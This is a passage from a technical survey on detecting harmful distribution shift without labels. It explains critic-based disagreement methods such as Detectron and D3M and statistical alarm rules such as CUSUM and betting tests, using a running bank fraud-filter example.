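This is exact, but nobody can compute Δ(f, y) without the new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, so that Δ(f, y) ≤ Δ(f, g). It follows that

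R_T ≤ R_S + Δ(f, g).

The operator has to estimate the right-hand side from samples. With n_S old and n_T new inputs that the critic didn't train on, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ after adding

√[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)].

Suppose the filter errs on 3% of old purchases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old purchases and 12% of new ones. The discrepancy is 10 points, so the bound is 13% before adding the sampling term. With 10,000 purchases in each sample and δ = 0.01, that term adds 3.4 points. With only 50 new purchases, it would add at least 21 points, so the bound needs large windows to be informative.

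The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to contradict the primary model, whereas the correct labels aren't chosen for that purpose. But the critic can only follow the kinds of rules it can represent. In the example with purchases between $200 and $500, the critic's discrepancy is 50 points. If the true rule is also a single cut-off, the filter can't be wrong on more than half of the new purchases, and the bound holds. If purchases from $200 to $350 are fraudulent and those from $350 to $500 are honest, the filter is wrong on all of these purchases and the bound fails. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. An operator therefore can't verify the assumption without labels and has to rely on how often it held elsewhere.

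The derivation also requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) gives a version that allows this relation to change by adding a term for the lowest total error that any single permitted model could achieve on the old and new data together. If thieves switch to small grocery orders that used to be honest, no single rule fits both periods and this term is large. Computing the term requires the new labels, so the critic cannot account for concept shift without them.

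### How flexible the critic should be

An unrestricted critic can contradict the primary model on every kind of input that has become more common and agree with it on the rest. Its discrepancy then equals the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the share of the data that any set of inputs makes up. This distance doesn't depend on the primary model. When purchases below $100 rise from a quarter of the data to all of it, an unrestricted critic reaches a discrepancy of 75 percentage points, even though the filter still labels every purchase correctly.

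Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to a linear function of the primary network's last hidden layer or of its logits, the raw class scores that the network converts to probabilities. The critic is simple, but it isn't trained independently of the complex primary network, because it depends on everything that network has learned. They tested the bound on 11 image data sets with many kinds of shift, using δ = 0.01. The table compares the bound with two methods that estimate accuracy from the primary network's confidence.

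| Method | Average difference between predicted and actual accuracy | Cases where the error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 26% |
| Critic on the hidden layer | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on the logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic on the logits, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |

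An unbiased estimate would overstate the error about half the time. The confidence-based methods did so less often, so they were too optimistic. The critic's bound was almost always above the true error, but it overstated the error by about 15 points on average. Restricting the critic to fewer combinations of the hidden features tightened the bound further, until it began to fall below the true error. Critics that were too restricted also took longer to train, which Rosenfeld and Garg suggest using as a rough warning.

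The table leaves out networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make old and new data look alike in the network's representation. A critic built on such a representation can hardly distinguish the two, so its discrepancy is small whether or not the labels are right. For these networks, the bound computed from the logits held in only 75% of cases.

Even a restricted critic can make a shift look more harmful than it is. When all the new purchases cost less than $100, a critic with a cut-off of $0 disagrees with the filter on all of them and on half of the old ones. The discrepancy is 50 points, even though the shift is harmless. Mishra and Liu attribute such results to inputs that are common in both samples, because training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree on them. They train another model to tell old inputs from new ones, then give less weight to disagreement on new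 inputs that resemble old ones. In their experiments, this produced tighter bounds that remained reliable.

Using a model that estimates how likely each purchase is to be new wouldn't help much with the small purchases. These make up a quarter of the old data and all of the new, so an ideal model would rate each as 80% likely to be new. Labelling them all fraudulent would then add 0.8 to the critic's training objective and subtract 0.5 for the old data, so the objective would still increase overall.

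### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a test designed for samples as small as ten inputs. It checks whether critics can disagree with the primary model more easily on the new inputs than on an equally large sample of old ones, but it doesn't estimate the error.

The critics are of the same type as the primary model and learn by the same algorithm, so the two are equally complex. On old examples, the training loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log p_g(y), where p_g(y) is the critic's probability for the correct label. On new inputs it is the disagreement cross-entropy,

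−[1/(N − 1)] Σ log p_g(c), summed over every class c except f(x),

where N is the number of classes and f(x) is the primary model's label. The loss is lowest when the critic gives that label no probability and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With two classes, this is the same as training on flipped labels.

Ginsberg and colleagues multiply the loss on new inputs by λ = 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs, so that accuracy on the old data comes first. With 50 new inputs, λ is 1/51, so contradicting the primary model on all 50 counts for 50/51, slightly less than one more correct label on the old data.

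After training one critic, the operator removes the inputs on which that critic disagrees with the primary model and trains another critic on the rest. The operator can repeat this until there are five critics. The test statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one critic disagreed with the primary model.

This share is inflated because the critics trained on the same inputs. Setting half of the inputs aside would avoid the problem, but five of the ten would be too few to measure a rate. Instead, the operator repeats the procedure 100 times with identical settings, each time on a random sample of m held-out old inputs. These 100 disagreement rates are inflated in the same way, and they form the null distribution, which is the distribution of rates to expect when nothing has changed. Detectron raises an alarm if the rate on the new inputs is above the 95th percentile of the null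 distribution.

Training must stop early because a large network can eventually memorise any small sample and contradict the primary model on all of it, whether the data is old or new. Both disagreement rates would then be 100%, making the test useless. Ginsberg and colleagues stop when accuracy on other held-out data drops by more than five percentage points. More generally, they suggest stopping before critics disagree with the primary model on more than about half of the old sample.

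A second version of the test averages the probabilities from the primary model and the critics for each input, then computes the entropy of the average, which is high when probability is spread over many classes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the entropies for the new inputs with those for the old ones. The 100 calibration runs again determine how small the p-value must be to raise an alarm.

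They tested both versions on three shifts. The AUROC of a tree-based heart-disease classifier trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary fell from 0.88 to 0.70 on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. The accuracy of a classifier that looks for cancer in tissue slides (the Camelyon17 data) fell from 93% to 81% on slides from a new hospital. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which each test detected the shift from 10, 20 and 50 inputs, with the false alarm rate set at 5%.

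| Test | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 2 / 0 / 32 | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 13 / 32 / 64 | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 |
| Model trained to tell old from new | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 45 / 88 / 100 | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 |

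The ordinary ensembles consist of networks that differ only in their random starting values, so comparing them with Detectron shows how much training for disagreement adds. It helped greatly on the tissue slides, where ordinary disagreement barely rose above the false alarm rate, and modestly on the photographs. The heart-disease comparison isolates this effect less well because Detectron used gradient-boosted trees there, while the ensembles used small neural networks.

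All three shifts were harmful, so the results don't show whether Detectron ignores harmless ones. A shift can also count as harmful without reducing accuracy. Ginsberg and colleagues call a covariate shift harmful if models that do well on the old data can disagree more on the new data. In the example with cut-offs, purchases between $200 and $500 meet this definition even if the true cut-off is $350, the same as the filter's. An alarm then means that the old data aren't enough to show that the filter is accurate on the new purchases, though it may still be right every time.

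Calibration can take up to 500 rounds of training (100 runs of five critics), but the operator can do this before deployment. Each new window then requires up to five more rounds and access to the old training data.

### D3M

D3M, by Nguyen and colleagues, avoids this retraining by drawing random variants of the primary model's last layer. It has three stages.

In the training stage, the operator builds a network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution for each class's score instead of a single number. The primary model's label is the class with the highest average probability over these distributions.

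In the calibration stage, the operator takes a random sample of m held-out old inputs and randomly draws scores for each input K times. For each draw, the program converts the scores to probabilities, flattened by a temperature setting, and samples a label from them. This produces K sets of labels, and the operator records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the primary model. Repeating this with many samples of inputs gives the null distribution.

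After deployment, the operator computes the same maximum for each window of m new inputs and raises an alarm if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of the null distribution. This takes only forward passes through the network, and the operator no longer needs the training data.

Nguyen and colleagues pick labels at random because draws from the last layer alone mostly agreed with the primary model. But this makes D3M less like a critic. If the flattened probability of the primary model's label is 0.95, a random label differs from it 5% of the time, and if the probability is 0.7, 30% of the time. The scores are also drawn independently for each input, so a set of labels doesn't come from one rival model. The disagreement rate therefore mainly tracks how unsure the primary model is. As with margin density, inputs that the model confidently misclassifies add little to the rate.

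With α = 0.10, D3M detected 38%, 25% and 69% of the shifts in the heart-disease data from 10, 20 and 50 patients. The rates were 40%, 45% and 74% for CIFAR-10.1, and 89%, 93% and 99% for Camelyon17. False alarms stayed below the permitted 10%. The heart-disease rates had standard deviations of 19 to 33 points across ten runs, which may be why detection fell from 10 to 20 patients.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to Detectron's, but their comparison gives D3M an advantage. Their figures for Detectron match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained with a false alarm rate of 5%, while D3M was allowed 10%. Nguyen and colleagues also omit the entropy version of Detectron, which detected the heart-disease shift in 88% of trials with 20 patients.

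Unlike the Detectron experiments, the D3M experiments include a shift that did little harm to the model's performance. In one test, a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted which patients would die within 14 days in each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods at a nominal level of 5%. Another test used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing shares of patients from other age groups. Performance dropped clearly, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

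### What the guarantees for D3M cover

Nguyen and colleagues also prove limits on false and missed alarms, but for an idealised version of D3M that applies to two-class problems in which the relation between inputs and labels doesn't change. This version searches all models whose error on the old data is no higher than the primary model's and finds the one that disagrees most, instead of drawing variants at random.

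If no model in this group disagrees with the primary model more on new data than on old, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow. This bound holds for any number of new inputs in the window.

Detection also requires the highest disagreement rate within the group to be greater on the new data than on the old. Two filters that each err on 3% of old purchases can already disagree on up to 6% of them, which may hide a moderate rise. If the highest rate is no greater on the new data, the detection rate stays on the order of α, no matter how many inputs the operator collects.

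When the condition holds, the number of new inputs needed is proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest discrepancy in the group and ε is the primary model's error on the old data. Monitoring a more accurate primary model therefore takes fewer new inputs. If ξ is 20 percentage points, raising ε from 3% to 8% reduces ξ − 2ε from 0.14 to 0.04, and the monitor needs about twelve times as many inputs if nothing else changes.

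These guarantees concern disagreement rather than accuracy. If the correct labelling rule is among the models considered, a real loss of accuracy implies that a contradicting model exists, because that rule is itself one. But the existence of a contradicting model doesn't imply a loss of accuracy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it would if the discrepancy were at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. But the discrepancy can't exceed that distance, so this condition can hold only in the trivial case where κ and ε are both zero.

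### Why earlier training losses fall short

Training can't maximise the disagreement discrepancy directly. The discrepancy counts labels, and a tiny change in a network's weights usually changes no label, so the count gives no direction for improvement. Critics are therefore trained on smooth substitutes such as the disagreement cross-entropy. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the substitutes used by Rosenfeld and Garg and in Detectron are inconsistent when there are three or more classes, meaning that minimising them can fail to maximise the discrepancy even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic.

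Suppose the primary model sorts patients into five levels of heart disease, and one kind of patient is twice as common in the new data as in the old. If agreement on the old data and disagreement on the new data have equal weight, the critic should contradict the primary model on these patients. But Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives the primary model's label a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four labels 1/6, so the critic still agrees with the primary model. With five classes, this happens for any kind of patient that has become more common by a factor of less than four. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the limit is 1.6.

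A critic trained this way understates how much disagreement is possible. For the error bound, that is dangerous, because a discrepancy that is too small makes the bound too low. Marchant and colleagues replace the loss on new inputs with

−log(1 − p_g(f(x))),

which lowers the probability of the primary model's label without spreading the remainder evenly over the others. For two classes, all three losses are equivalent, so the correction makes no difference to a fraud filter or to the two-class results on heart disease and tissue slides.

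The paper also gives a proof that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the result seems to need a further condition. In the example, the new loss is also minimised when the primary model's label has a probability of 1/3, however the other 2/3 is divided. If the other four classes each had 1/6, the critic would again agree with the primary model. In practice, gradient training raises the most probable alternative fastest, which makes an even split less likely.

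Marchant and colleagues tested the new loss in Detectron on the heart data with all five levels of disease, using gradient-boosted trees and 500 repetitions. The table gives the AUROC for telling shifted samples from unshifted ones.

| Patients in the sample | Detectron's original loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The gain is largest for small samples, where Detectron is most useful, but it was measured on only one data set. A repeat of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments tested the error bound on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. With either loss, however, the bound failed more often than it should have when δ was small. The new loss improves the search for a critic, but the correct labels can still differ from the primary model's predictions by more than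 any permitted critic does.

### Critics on data streams

Critics have mostly been used with fixed data sets and models trained on them all at once. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tests them on data streams, with models that keep learning as inputs arrive. The ensembles contained either 100 small neural networks or 100 incremental decision trees, which add a branch once enough inputs support it.

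Their monitor splits each batch of new inputs into two consecutive parts and makes a copy of the ensemble for each. It labels each input with the opposite of the ensemble's prediction and trains each copy on its part. The monitor then measures how often each pair of members within a copy disagrees, and raises an alarm if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds a significant difference between the two copies' disagreement rates. It therefore compares two stretches of recent data, rather than new data with a fixed reference sample.

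Sá Neves and colleagues ran the monitor on artificial streams of 90,000 inputs with five drifts each. The neural networks raised 0 to 6 false alarms per stream, while the trees raised up to 18 on the streams in the table. The table covers abrupt drifts and gives delays as numbers of inputs.

| Stream | Networks, mean delay | Networks, false alarms | Trees, mean delay | Trees, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
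| RBF2 | 910 | 4 | 2,840 | 12 |
| SEA0 | 365 | 1 | 2,025 | 0 |
| SEA1 | 980 | 0 | 1,775 | 6 |
| SEA2 | 1,620 | 1 | 2,275 | 5 |
| Hyp0 | 685 | 1 | 1,400 | 17 |
| Hyp1 | 490 | 0 | 2,000 | 18 |

The trees were slower on all six streams. When the same streams drifted gradually, they were slower on four and slightly faster on two. Even so, 18 false alarms is not many for a monitor that uses no labels. Some detectors that compared only inputs raised more than 100 on a single stream, and one reached 190. Detectors that tracked the actual error rate usually did better than the trees, but they need labels.

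The rule that assigns labels changed in some of the streams. The ensembles probably reacted to these drifts because they kept learning from labelled data, as STUDD's teacher did in the 2026 benchmark. These results, too, may not carry over to a bank whose labels arrive months late.

Sá Neves and colleagues attribute the poor results to the rigidity of the trees. A neural network can adjust all its weights in response to a few flipped labels, whereas an incremental tree learns mainly by adding branches, and the splits made on older data continue to shape its predictions. Brief training on flipped labels may hardly alter the tree, so the disagreement doesn't reflect how much the new data could change the model.

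The experiment doesn't isolate rigidity as the cause, because the trees and networks differ in many other ways. Rigidity could explain the long delays, but it doesn't readily explain the false alarms. If flipped labels barely changed the trees, the two copies should stay alike and the test should seldom find a difference. The false alarms suggest noise instead, perhaps from branches that appear in only one copy.

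The significance test may also contribute. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats the disagreement rates of different pairs as independent observations, but in an ensemble of 100 members, each member belongs to 99 of the 4,950 pairs. One unusual tree can therefore shift many of the rates at once, and the test will overstate the significance of a difference. The same flaw affects the networks, but it could matter more for tree ensembles if their members change abruptly.

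A direct test of the rigidity account would vary only how easily the trees can change, keeping the streams and the alarm rule the same. Sá Neves and colleagues used three kinds of tree, including kinds that can prune or replace branches, but report one set of results for trees as a whole. They suggest, but don't test, restructuring trees through their underlying rules as a remedy. Detectron succeeded with gradient-boosted trees on the heart data, which shows that tree-based critics can work when they learn from a whole data set at once. That fits the rigidity account, though Detectron also calibrates its threshold on held-out samples, which the streaming monitor doesn't do.

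## Choosing the statistical test and the alarm threshold

The disagreement rate varies by chance even when nothing has changed, so every monitor needs a rule for telling a real change from noise. The operator has to choose what to count, how many inputs to count it over, which reference data to compare against and how often to test. These choices determine how many false alarms the monitor raises and how quickly it detects a shift.

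Suppose the bank handles 1,000 purchases an hour and runs a second model beside its fraud filter. The two models normally label 4% of purchases differently. Every half hour, the bank counts the disagreements among the latest 500 purchases.

### Counting disagreements in a window

If each purchase independently has a 4% chance of causing a disagreement, the count in a window of n purchases follows a binomial distribution. With p₀ = 0.04 and n = 500, the expected count is np₀ = 20 and the standard deviation is √(np₀(1 − p₀)) = 4.4. Suppose one window contains x = 30 disagreements. The usual test statistic is

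z = (x − np₀) / √(np₀(1 − p₀)) = (30 − 20) / 4.4 = 2.3.

On a normal curve, the chance of a value at least this high is 1.1%. The exact binomial probability is

P(X ≥ 30) = Σₖ₌₃₀⁵⁰⁰ C(500, k) · 0.04ᵏ · 0.96⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 2.0%,

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k purchases out of 500. The normal curve understates the probability because rare events have a longer tail on the high side, and the error grows at the strict limits that monitors need. For 36 disagreements, the normal curve gives 0.013% and the exact calculation 0.061%.

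Whether 30 disagreements should trigger an alarm depends on the false alarm rate the bank accepts. At 5% per window, the lowest permissible cut-off is 28 disagreements, so 30 would trigger an alarm. At 1%, the cut-off rises to 32, and 30 would not trigger one.

Longer windows make small changes easier to detect. If the disagreement rate rises from 4% to 6%, a window of 500 purchases reaches the cut-off of 32 disagreements only 38% of the time. A window of 2,000, with its own 1% cut-off of 102, reaches it 96% of the time. But the bank then waits two hours for each result, and a ten-minute attack is diluted by nearly two hours of ordinary purchases.

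### When the reference rate is itself an estimate

The calculation above treats the 4% as exact. Suppose the bank estimated it from 1,000 reference purchases, of which 40 caused a disagreement. The two-proportion test allows for the uncertainty in both samples. It first pools them to get a common rate, p̂ = (40 + 30) / 1,500 = 4.67%, and then computes

z = (0.06 − 0.04) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/1,000 + 1/500)] = 0.02 / 0.01155 = 1.73.

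The chance of a difference at least this large is now 4.2% by the normal approximation. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 70 disagreements as fixed and calculates the chance that 30 or more would fall among the 500 recent purchases. That chance is 5.7%, up from an exact probability of 2.0% when the reference rate was treated as certain, so the same 30 disagreements no longer justify an alarm even at the 5% level. With 20,000 reference purchases, uncertainty in the reference rate would widen the standard error by only about 1%.

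A small reference sample causes a worse problem when the bank reuses it for every window. If the true rate is 4%, nearly one in five samples of 1,000 contains 34 disagreements or fewer. A bank that got 34 and treated 3.4% as exact would set its cut-off for a 1% false alarm rate at 28. Ordinary windows reach 28 disagreements 4.9% of the time, so the false alarm rate would stay at about five times the intended rate until the bank measured its reference rate again.

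The reference data also have to be new to both models. If the second model trained on the reference purchases, it may disagree with the filter on only 2% of them. A new window with the ordinary 20 disagreements would then look as if disagreement had doubled. This is why Predict-Detect measures ordinary disagreement on the tenth of the data it leaves out of training.

The reference standard deviation must also be that of the quantity being tested. Predict-Detect calculates its standard deviation from ten held-out parts but applies it to a running average. For independent inputs, a running average with N = 1,000 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(2N − 1)), or 0.44 percentage points at p = 4%. If each held-out part contains 100 purchases, the standard deviation of their rates is 1.96 points. An alarm limit of three of these standard deviations would equal more than 13 standard deviations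 of the running average, so only a very large change would reach it.

### Testing divergence scores

Counting labels ignores how far apart the models' probabilities are. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of divergence scores. Let F_ref(s) be the share of reference inputs with a score of at most s, and F_win(s) the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

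D = maxₛ |F_win(s) − F_ref(s)|.

With m reference inputs and n inputs in the window, D is significant at the 1% level if it exceeds roughly 1.63 · √(1/m + 1/n). For the 5% level, 1.36 replaces 1.63. With 1,000 reference purchases and a window of 500, the 1% limit is 0.089, so the curves have to differ by about nine percentage points somewhere.

This makes the test good at detecting small changes in many scores. If the share of purchases with a divergence score below 0.05 falls from 80% to 70%, D will be around 0.10 and will usually exceed the limit, even if no purchase gets a different label. But if the disagreement rate rises from 4% to 6% and the other scores stay the same, the underlying curves differ by only two percentage points, and the count of disagreements is the better statistic.

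The formula assumes independent inputs and continuous scores. Identical scores (ties) are common when a model rounds its probabilities or gives almost everything a score of 0, and having many of them makes the formula's limit too cautious. Ties also cause programming errors. Leong had to correct how the detector's code handled them and rerun 800 experiments, although the results hardly changed.

Leong's experiments with stream detectors, which track one classifier's scores rather than the disagreement between two, also show how much the size of the reference sample matters. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector used windows of 100 inputs. With a reference of 100 scores, it detected 4 of 10 streams in which the share of shifted inputs rose gradually to 30%. With 500, it detected all 10, because the larger sample allowed a lower limit for D (0.187 instead of 0.292).

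### Permutation tests

For many statistics, such as the average divergence score or the similarity of two models' representations, no simple formula gives the null distribution. A permutation test builds it from the data by shuffling the labels "reference" and "window" among the inputs. If nothing has changed, these labels are arbitrary, so shuffling them should produce similar values of the statistic.

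The bank has 1,500 recorded results, 70 of which are disagreements. It shuffles them, takes 500 as a pretend window and counts the disagreements. If it does this 999 times, about 56 pretend windows will contain 30 or more disagreements. The p-value is (56 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5.7%, the same as from Fisher's test, which is the exact version of this procedure. The bank doesn't have to run either model again, because it only rearranges stored results.

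Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, use this kind of calibration to detect batches that contain adversarial images. Their method examines the internal features of one classifier and involves no second model, but the calibration would work the same way for disagreement. Their statistic T combines two differences between a reference set X of clean images and a new batch Y. One is the difference in how widely the features spread, and the other is the difference in how the features respond to slight random noise. The calibration has four steps:

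1. Compute T(X, Y) for the real reference set and batch.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and divide them into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute T for the shuffled sets, and repeat this R times.
4. Raise an alarm if (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one) / (R + 1) is no greater than α.

The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible shuffles. If the batch is clean, the real value is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 values, apart from ties, which only make an alarm less likely. Zhou and colleagues use α = 0.05 and R = 100, so the alarm goes off if at most four shuffled values match or exceed the real one. The chance of this is at most 5/101, or 4.95%. (On clean batches of 50 images, they measured 3.8%.)

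The guarantee holds for any number of shuffles, but the smallest possible p-value with R shuffles is 1/(R + 1), so with too few shuffles the alarm can never go off. With 100 shuffles, it can't go off at any significance level below about 1%.

The proof requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. It also requires the operator to fix everything else about the statistic without using the samples under test. Zhou and colleagues estimate the weights that combine their two measures from separate clean images and keep them the same in every shuffle. Similarly, the operator of a disagreement monitor has to fix both models in advance. Detectron trains its critics on the inputs it tests, so it has to repeat the training on old samples.

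Calibration controls the false alarm rate for any statistic, but the choice of statistic determines which changes the test can detect. Zhou and colleagues tested batches of 50 images in which 20% were adversarial. Their measure of feature spread raised an alarm in 78% of batches, and their combined statistic in 35%. An earlier statistic, which compares average features, raised an alarm in 5%, barely more than its 4% on clean batches. The combined statistic detected fewer of the adversarial batches than feature spread alone because the second measure added more noise than information. None of these tests can distinguish an attack from a harmless shift that changes the same features.

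### The cost of testing again and again

A false alarm rate of 1% per window sounds low, but the bank tests 48 windows a day. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a day is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴⁸ = 38%.

A false alarm rate of α per window means an average of 1/α windows between false alarms. At 1%, that is 100 windows, or just over two days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the bank tests each window at 0.05/48, or 0.104%. This works whether or not the windows are independent. If they are, the bank can use the slightly looser Šidák correction, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/48), or 0.107%. A permutation test needs at least 959 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni level.

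The table gives the exact binomial results for three cut-offs, one for each of the limits above (5%, 1% and 0.104% per window). The last two columns are for a disagreement rate that has risen to 6%.

| Alarm at | False alarm rate per window | Chance of a false alarm in a day | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm per window after the rise | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
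| 28 disagreements | 4.9% | 91% | 10 hours | 67% | 45 minutes |
| 32 disagreements | 0.69% | 28% | 3 days | 38% | 1.3 hours |
| 36 disagreements | 0.06% | 2.9% | 34 days | 15% | 3.3 hours |

Moving from the loosest cut-off to the strictest makes false alarms about 80 times rarer and the detection delay about four and a half times longer. This is often worthwhile for a lasting shift, since the monitor tests again every half hour. But if an attack lasts only one window, the change cuts the chance of detecting it from 67% to 15%.

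Bonferroni correction covers a fixed number of tests, and even the strictest cut-off gives a 59% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. The average time between false alarms is therefore the more useful target for a monitor that runs indefinitely. The bank also has to count every test. If it tests ten categories of merchant separately, it runs 480 tests a day instead of 48.

### Adding up small excesses

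Separate windows waste information. Three successive windows with 28, 29 and 30 disagreements would each pass a cut-off of 32, although together they are strong evidence of a change. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the evidence forward. After each input it updates a total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − p₀ − k),

where dₜ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the total drift downward in normal conditions. A common choice is half the rise that the operator wants to detect.

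To detect a rise from 4% to 6%, the bank sets k = 0.01. Each disagreement adds 0.95 to the total and each agreement subtracts 0.05. On average, the total falls by 0.01 per purchase at a rate of 4%, so it keeps returning to zero, and grows by 0.01 per purchase at 6%. By a standard approximation, a limit of h = 18 gives one false alarm about every five weeks, which is close to the rate for the strictest cut-off in the table. After a rise to 6%, the alarm comes after about 1,600 purchases on average, compared with about 3,300 for the windows.

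The Page–Hinkley test, which STUDD uses, replaces the fixed reference rate with the running average d̄ᵢ of the values so far. It computes

mₜ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (dᵢ − d̄ᵢ − δ)

and raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its own lowest past value by more than a limit λ. Here δ is the allowance. With a fixed reference rate in place of d̄ᵢ, this is the same as CUSUM. The running average spares the operator from collecting reference data, but it also moves toward the new level after a shift. If disagreement rises slowly enough, the test adapts to it and never raises an alarm.

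Leong compared CUSUM with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector in a simulation, again on one classifier's scores. From a known moment, a fixed share of the inputs came from a shifted distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector needed a share of 20% to detect the shift in at least 80% of the streams. CUSUM did so at 4%, after about 930 inputs. At 12%, CUSUM detected the shift in every stream, after 88 inputs on average, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector detected it in 55% and took 1,421 inputs. The simulated scores came from a truncated normal curve, and the detectors had somewhat different false alarm rates, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap.

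### A test that the operator can check at any time

A binomial p-value is valid for a window whose length the bank fixed in advance. If the bank recalculates the p-value after every purchase and stops at the first value below 1%, it will eventually get a false alarm even if nothing changes.

A betting test avoids this. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of W₀ = 1, bets on disagreement at fair odds, and multiplies the stake after each input:

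Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · [1 + λₜ(dₜ − p₀)].

The monitor must set the bet size λₜ before observing dₜ. It raises the alarm when Wₜ reaches 1/α.

With p₀ = 0.04 and λ = 0.52, each disagreement multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each agreement multiplies it by 0.979. The window with 30 disagreements in 500 purchases brings it to

1.5³⁰ · 0.979167⁴⁷⁰ = 9.7.

This is well short of the 100 needed for α = 1%. If the rate stays at 6%, the stake reaches 100 after a little over 1,000 purchases on average.

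In normal conditions the average multiplier is 0.04 · 1.5 + 0.96 · 0.979 = 1, so the expected stake never grows. Even if the bank stops as soon as the stake reaches 100, the expected final stake is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 100 were greater than 1%, those cases alone would bring the average above 1, contradicting this limit. The chance that the stake *ever* reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, however often the bank checks. This result is called Ville's inequality.

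Several things break the guarantee:

- **An estimated reference rate.** If the true rate is slightly above p₀, the bets are no longer fair. In Leong's simulation with α = 5% and streams of 500 inputs, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the test knew the true mean, but up to 4.5% when it estimated the mean from 500 scores. With 2,000 scores, the maximum was 2.2%. Longer streams are riskier. If the bank uses 4% but the true rate is 4.2%, a test that adjusts its bets to past results will probably raise a false alarm within a week or two.
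- **Bets that depend on the result.** Leong found and corrected this error in an earlier version of the code, where the size of the bet wasn't fixed before the input arrived.
- **Correlated inputs.** The chance of a disagreement has to be p₀ given everything that came before. If one disagreement makes another more likely, the bank can win repeatedly by betting more after each one.
- **Restarts.** Each new test has its own chance of a false alarm.

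Restarts are hard to avoid, because the stake usually shrinks in normal conditions. After one quiet day in the example, it would typically be about e⁻⁹⁶. If the disagreement rate then rose to 6%, it would take most of another day for the stake to get back to 1. Resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls lower solves this, but it turns the procedure into CUSUM. The logarithm of the stake rises by 0.405 for a disagreement and falls by 0.021 for an agreement, almost the same 19-to-1 ratio as the steps of 0.95 and 0.05 above. With resetting, the bank has an average time between false alarms instead of a limit on the probability of ever having one.

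Leong also tried a compromise that starts a new test at every input, keeps the latest 50 running and raises the alarm threshold from 1/α to 50/α. This correction covers only 50 starts, and a long stream has many more. To limit false alarms over the whole stream, an operator could give successive tests ever smaller shares of α that total at most α.

A betting test can be checked at any time, but that doesn't make it faster. When Leong gave a betting test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector the same 500 reference scores, the betting test needed 35.7 inputs on average to detect an abrupt change, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector needed 27.5. Leong had earlier claimed an advantage for the betting test on weak shifts, but withdrew the claim after the advantage disappeared when both used the same reference.

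### Correlated inputs and overlapping windows

All the formulas above assume that inputs are independent. Purchases often aren't. One customer may make five similar purchases in an hour, and the models may disagree on all of them. If inputs arrive in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard deviation in the bank's window is then 7.6 instead of 4.4, and a count of 30 is only 1.3 standard deviations above the normal count.

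Ordinary shuffling scatters purchases from the same customer or hour across the two samples, which makes the null distribution too narrow. The bank can instead keep each customer's or each hour's purchases together when it shuffles, or keep only one purchase per customer. Leong suggests sampling once per session for a similar reason, but notes that this may not remove all the dependence.

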